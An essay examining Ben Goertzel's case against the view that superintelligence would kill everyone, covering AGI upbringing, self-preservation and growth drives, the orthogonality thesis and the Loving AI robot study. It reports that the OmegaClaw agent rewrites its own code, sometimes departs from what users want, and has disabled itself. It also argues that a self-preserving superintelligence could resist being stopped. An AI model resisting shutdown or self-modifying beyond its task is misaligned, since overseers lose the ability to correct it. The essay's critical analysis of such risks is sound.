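In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Goertzel has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s and was for a time head of research at the institute Yudkowsky founded. In October 2025 Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, granted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction. He objected to the leap from there to near-certain death. His reasons for expecting something better come down to three premises:

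1. An AGI's values depend on how people design it, who owns it, and what it does while it is learning.
2. Open-ended minds seek both to preserve themselves and to go beyond what they have been.
3. Greater intelligence tends to bring wider compassion, so a superintelligence may well converge on it.

Goertzel is most confident about design and upbringing. Yudkowsky has argued that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel thinks that is probably true but irrelevant, because nobody will pick a mind at random. He expects people to create "mind children" that start out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

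He developed the comparison in a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to end badly. In the transcript, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that raising a warm and loving child is "not that hard", and that his three adult children are pretty nice people. Shapira replied that nobody can easily tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it is built in, and said engineers would have to give an AGI the right motivations from the start. This concedes a good deal, because evolution has already prepared a child to learn kindness, while AI developers have to supply that preparation themselves. Goertzel considers this a major engineering task, comparable to building a laptop or a bridge, and thinks it will be harder to fund the work in an industry that cares more about profit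 and national security.

His own experiments show some of the difficulty. OmegaClaw, an AI agent from his team, combines an LLM with a long-term memory and can rewrite its own code while talking to its user. It sometimes misunderstands what the user wants and does something else, and it has occasionally disabled itself. The team now has it try out changes on a clone first. Goertzel points out that OmegaClaw is too weak to be dangerous and did not yet have the compassionate goal system he plans for it. Its failures therefore don't refute his premise, which he has yet to test on the kind of system it describes.

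He has also tried to prove that a good AGI would stay good as it rewrote itself. He believes he has found designs whose goals would very probably remain stable once the machine is intelligent enough to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove the same for a machine of roughly human intelligence, so his mathematics helps least in the period he considers most dangerous, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. He thinks that period is dangerous because many people will be trying to use AGIs for their own ends.

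Goertzel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more than the title of his reply suggests. As one of his readers commented, they object to superintelligence built with current methods, not to every conceivable kind. Goertzel also thinks LLMs are the wrong basis for AGI. They disagree about whether a better design is within reach and whether people should race to build it.

### Self-preservation, growth and evil

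The premise about two drives comes from a theory of "open-ended intelligence" by David Weinbaum, whom Goertzel calls Weaver, and Viktoras Veitas. In their theory, a mind tries both to maintain its boundaries and identity (individuation) and to grow into something new (self-transcendence). In *The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), Goertzel explores the idea that AGIs would be open-ended intelligences in this sense, meaning living, self-organising systems that evolve along with their surroundings. He concludes that people should form mutually beneficial relationships with these systems as they grow, instead of trying to work out in theory what an isolated machine would do.

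He uses the theory to argue that superintelligences are unlikely to be fanatics. He says a mind that can rework itself would naturally move towards complexity and nuance, so it would be odd for it to understand the universe deeply and remain stupidly fixed on one goal. He also thinks attempts to hold a superintelligence to a fixed purpose will fail, because somebody will connect it to something else and the larger system will evolve.

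In September 2026 Goertzel applied the theory to his competitors in a reply to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had called on the leading companies to "pace the frontier", or improve their models more slowly. According to Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Amodei wanted them to avoid a catastrophe and still develop AGI that would end disease and solve the climate crisis. Hattiangadi and colleagues themselves think the race to build ever larger systems is a bigger threat than an AGI apocalypse. In his reply, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) found much of what the worried researchers say reasonable, but thought they had mixed sincere concern with self-interest and elitism.

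Goertzel argued that evil is an imbalance in a system rather than a kind of person. A mind can become trapped within rigid boundaries from too much individuation or dissolve from too little. It can also stagnate from too little change or become grandiose from too much. The usual cause, in his view, is struggle over limited resources. He said this imbalance can happen to companies, nations and combinations of humans and AI, and that it had happened to him more than once.

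This is a plausible account of some human wrongdoing, and more useful than dividing the world into heroes and villains. But balanced drives don't make a superintelligence safe. A farmer who ploughs up a field full of mice may be a balanced person. A superintelligence could likewise keep its two drives in balance and still harm people because it needs something they have. A drive for self-preservation would also give it a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

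The theory also gives some support to Amodei. If struggle over resources turns minds bad, a race between companies and governments is a poor setting for raising one. Goertzel answers that a pause can't work. Inspectors could enforce one only if AGI needed huge computing centres that they could find and watch, and he expects Hyperon to show that it doesn't. If he is wrong about the hardware, his main practical objection to a pause is much weaker.

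### Does intelligence bring compassion?

The orthogonality thesis challenges the claim that superintelligence tends towards compassion. According to the thesis, any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could in principle have making paperclips as its only goal. If the thesis is right, a machine's intelligence isn't enough to conclude that it will be kind, though machines like the paperclip maker may still be unlikely.

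Goertzel said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassion "even if it starts off kind of nasty", but that he had tried to convince himself of this and had not quite managed to. Shapira thought this meant he accepted the thesis, at least in part. Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading". Shapira then separated three questions: whether an intelligent machine with terrible values is possible, whether a large share of possible machines are like that, and whether people will build one. Goertzel thought the answer to the first was probably yes, was unsure about the second, and said people should care about the third.

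Goertzel accepts the orthogonality thesis but objects to how people use it. He is right that the thesis alone can't show that doom is likely, because that also requires an argument about what developers will build. But the thesis isn't dishonest, and he hasn't shown that a nasty AGI would turn nice, which is a good reason to keep the thesis in mind.

In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel offers two pieces of evidence that intelligence and values go together. He first says that developers can influence the behaviour of LLMs through training. This supports his point about upbringing, but if training can move the same model towards kindness or cruelty, intelligence alone does not determine its values. He also argues that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms and tend to show more warmth, and that humans, who are more intelligent still, extend their compassion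 more widely than most mammals do.

The comparison is flawed because mammals differ from reptiles in more than intelligence. They feed their young, and many live in groups whose members depend on one another. In the 2004 essay, Goertzel himself traced human compassion to small tribes, where keeping the others alive and healthy improved each person's own chances. He found it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large modern society, where kindness brings less direct benefit. By that explanation, compassion comes from mutual dependence, and a superintelligence might not depend on humans. An AGI could still learn compassion from human writing and company, but that compassion would come from its upbringing rather than its intelligence.

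Goertzel has since doubted that mammalian feelings would be a useful safeguard. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving superintelligences "maternal instincts" so that they would care for people. Goertzel replied that it would be very hard to instil something so specifically human in a much more capable mind. He would rather start with a machine whose reasoning people can inspect and whose changes to itself they can audit.

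He also expects superintelligences to cooperate, because agents that share ideas freely can solve more problems than agents that hide them. He imagines them forming a "mindplex", something between a single mind and a society. But they could cooperate with one another while ignoring humans, and he told Shapira that a mindplex could be malevolent.

Shapira suggested that people and machines share one "game board", so a machine could reach its goals in ways that leave people worse off. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He said he can beat his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at freeze tag, but that this hardly sums up what he has achieved in his life. The children are safe with him because he loves them, though, and his analogy leaves open whether a superintelligence would love people.

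### Unconditional love from a robot

Goertzel's spiritual language is clearest in the Loving AI project. In September 2017, Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues tested whether Sophia, a humanlike robot from Hanson Robotics, could guide people in meditation (*Loving AI*, 2017). Ten participants in Hong Kong wore heart monitors and each spent 10 to 15 minutes with the robot, which talked with them about consciousness, led them through exercises and copied their facial expressions. They answered questionnaires about love, mood and resilience before and after the session.

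On average, the participants reported more loving feelings, especially towards robots, and a better mood, and their heart rates fell. The researchers called the study "an exciting success" but also called the results "preliminary and inconclusive". The second description is better because they had no matched control group, so they could not tell whether a human teacher, a recording or sitting quietly would have worked as well. They also changed the robot before the last three sessions so that it copied people's blinks, and those three participants felt the strongest connection.

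In one of those sessions the robot stopped talking for at least eight minutes, apparently because of a fault, while it and the participant sat facing each other with their eyes closed. The participant later said he had a transcendent experience. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected the experience might have been less profound if the robot had worked properly.

Goertzel separated the science from his personal impression that people had felt "the Unconditional Love that the universe as a whole feels for them", which he admitted sounded "a bit out there". The study could at most show that the robot made people feel loved. He noted that a robot can make people feel seen without fully understanding them, and for the same reason their warm feelings are weak evidence of whether a machine wishes them well.

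He was still talking this way in 2026, when he speculated to Shapira that a superintelligence might notice an "ambient field" of other superintelligences that humans have been too dumb to see, except perhaps in small inklings. In his argument about catastrophe, he says people should first make sure that AGI doesn't destroy or badly harm them, then use it to meet everyone's basic needs, and after that pursue the cosmist hope of exploring what else minds might become.

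### Since 2010

In the manifesto, Goertzel wrote that nobody could know what a built god would do, and he still says that nobody can rationally know what a society of superintelligences will be like. But he now suggests that a superintelligence's builders could know its aims by giving it compassionate goals and relying on it to preserve them. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research, Goertzel said yes, because he thinks his own group can reach AGI first. This is a strange reason for confidence, since he also wants no single party to be in charge.

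He has also become more protective of humanity. In the manifesto he preferred a free world without humans to a fascist one with them. Now he has "mixed feelings" about the idea that a worthy successor should replace people, and says that as a husband, father and grandfather he would very much like the species to continue. In his argument about avoiding catastrophe, he counts killing or enslaving humanity as a catastrophe, however magnificent the minds that follow. He doesn't count it as one if people choose, over generations, to become something else.

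Goertzel's uncertainty about how superintelligence will turn out has barely changed since 2004. In his essay that year, he listed three possibilities: the choices people make now will shape later minds, those minds will end up much the same whatever people do, or humanity will join a realm that other minds already occupy. He had no idea how likely each was. All three came up again in the Shapira debate, and he still couldn't rule any out.

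Building AGI carefully makes sense in any of these cases, since it might help and would do little harm, but building it quickly is harder to justify. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that people who hold back beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure her diseases. Delay does carry that harm, but a rushed mistake could do far more if the first AGI's character shapes everything after it. He also fears that humanity will destroy itself without AGI's help, but when Shapira asked how likely that was, he said he couldn't put a believable number on it. Without a rough estimate, he can't show that hurrying is safer than waiting.
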